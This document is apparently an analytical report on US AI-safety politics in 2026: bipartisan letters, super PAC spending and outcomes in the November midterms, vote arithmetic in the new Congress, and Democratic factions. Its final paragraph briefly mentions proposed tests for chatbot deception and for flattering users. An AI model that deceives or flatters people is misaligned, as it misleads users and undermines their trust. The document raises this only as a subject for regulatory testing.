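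Other campaigners made a smaller demand. A week before the Senate letter, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A union and a conservative group can both want to read the framework without agreeing on what it should contain. It was still secret on 6 October, when Democrats were pressing for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

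Members of Congress from both parties also found it easier to write to the administration than to pass a bill. The House's bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) urged Trump to work with China on AI testing and incident reports. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the White House for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Both letters treated AI largely as a matter of national security. They support the view that Republicans will back safety demands framed that way, but neither letter required anyone to vote to impose a duty on a company.

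On 7 October a progressive group called Guardrails Action took a harsher approach, warning politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). That day the super PAC Guardrails Alliance, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, began a campaign against Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts who had AI-industry support (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

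The two September letters and the October warning suggest a trade-off between how broad a coalition is and how much pressure it puts on politicians. Groups from left and right could jointly ask for a document, but the campaign that threatened politicians' careers was progressive. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and their organisers had different aims. A threat may also sway a politician whom more signatures would not, even a Republican with no sympathy for the people making it.

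Conservative critics of AI might support stronger demands on some subjects. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports that they tend to favour measures such as limits on children's access to chatbots or on building data centres. It finds their proposals vaguer on labour, where regulation is awkward for Republicans. A left-right platform could therefore include strong rules to protect children, but a union that joined it might gain little on jobs.

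### What the midterms showed

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections. Of this, $44.4 million came from committees that wanted stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry's side. The campaign for regulation no longer lacked election money, though much of it came from the AI company Anthropic. Gage found no election spending by AI ethics groups.

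| Group | Main backers | What it did | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz's founders, OpenAI's president and his wife | Supported candidates of both parties | Lost in three competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Supported candidates of both parties | Democrats won, Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | Opposed four Republicans and a Democrat | All five lost |
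| Tomorrow Together | Led by Democratic campaigners | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) says that the safety committees "won big" and that industry spending failed. He counts one competitive race for Leading the Future, in South Carolina, and Gage counts three, but both say the group lost every race they count as competitive. Hashim expects legislators who feared the industry's money to become bolder now that they have less reason to fear it, which could matter more than any single seat.

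The results don't show that voters rewarded candidates for supporting AI safety. Gage names nine general-election candidates whom Public First backed. All four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Of the five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for eight of the nine candidates, compared with five for predicting that everyone Public First backed would win.

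The two networks backed opposing candidates in one Florida House race. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. A single race is weak evidence, but it fits the same pattern, in which party mattered more than AI money.

The same caution applies to the perfect record of the two groups that attacked candidates. Their 11 targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, so it is slightly better evidence that the attacks worked, though he may have lost for local reasons.

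In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter who already planned to vote for a Democrat could call the issue a major factor without it changing their vote.

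The ballot measures are better evidence of agreement between left and right, because voters could oppose a data centre without choosing a party. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. Gage describes this as the fight in which left-wing and pro-Trump populists are on the same side. But here too, the two sides mostly agreed to stop something. A voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about superintelligence could vote the same way and want quite different laws from Congress.

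The elections were a mixed result for safety groups trying to keep the subject bipartisan. Public First had deliberately supported Republicans, and most of the Republicans whom Gage names will not be in Congress. They lost their chance to help because their party had a bad year, not because safety groups had joined with civil-rights organisations.

### The votes in the new Congress

The elections changed how many Republicans a safety bill needs. The morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members to override him, assuming no Democrat defected.

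A clause against discrimination would therefore be less of an obstacle in the Senate than it was in 2025, but it might still provoke a veto. Trump has made opposition to "woke AI" part of his policy, and his order on state laws singled out Colorado's act. He might sign a law on dangerous models but veto one that also revived the duties in Colorado's act. That would give safety groups a new reason to keep discrimination and dangerous models in separate bills, even though they now have more allies on the left.

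Forecasts of what Trump will do differ. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to produce light regulation. Hashim thinks Trump may accept a strong law because AI companies are softening their opposition and the public is increasingly worried. Hashim predicts a bill in the first months of 2027 with compulsory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption than in the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passes something like that, ARI will have been right to refuse the June draft. But this is still a forecast, and someone who expects dangerous systems very soon would also weigh the risk of waiting.

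The larger majority may make disagreements among Democrats more important. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes progressives who want data-centre moratoriums and protection for workers, others who would start with disclosure rules and limits on addictive features for children, and a group that wants independent audits of frontier models. It quotes a party insider who said there was no plan, only "various tribes warring in the dark". Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver.

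A Congress in a hurry could put many of these demands into one law. Before the elections, Leicht predicted a short period in which legislators would want to pass something on AI and every important group would expect to get some of what it wanted. He is sceptical of a mass movement for AI safety, but he also thinks stand-alone frontier rules would be easy to discard in such negotiations. He advises safety advocates to build their aims into bills on popular subjects. A child-safety law, for example, could require tests for deception and for chatbots' tendency to flatter users, which also matter in more powerful systems. An ethics group could likewise write a test for discrimination into a law on jobs. Neither group would then have to defend a separate clause that the other's allies might trade away.
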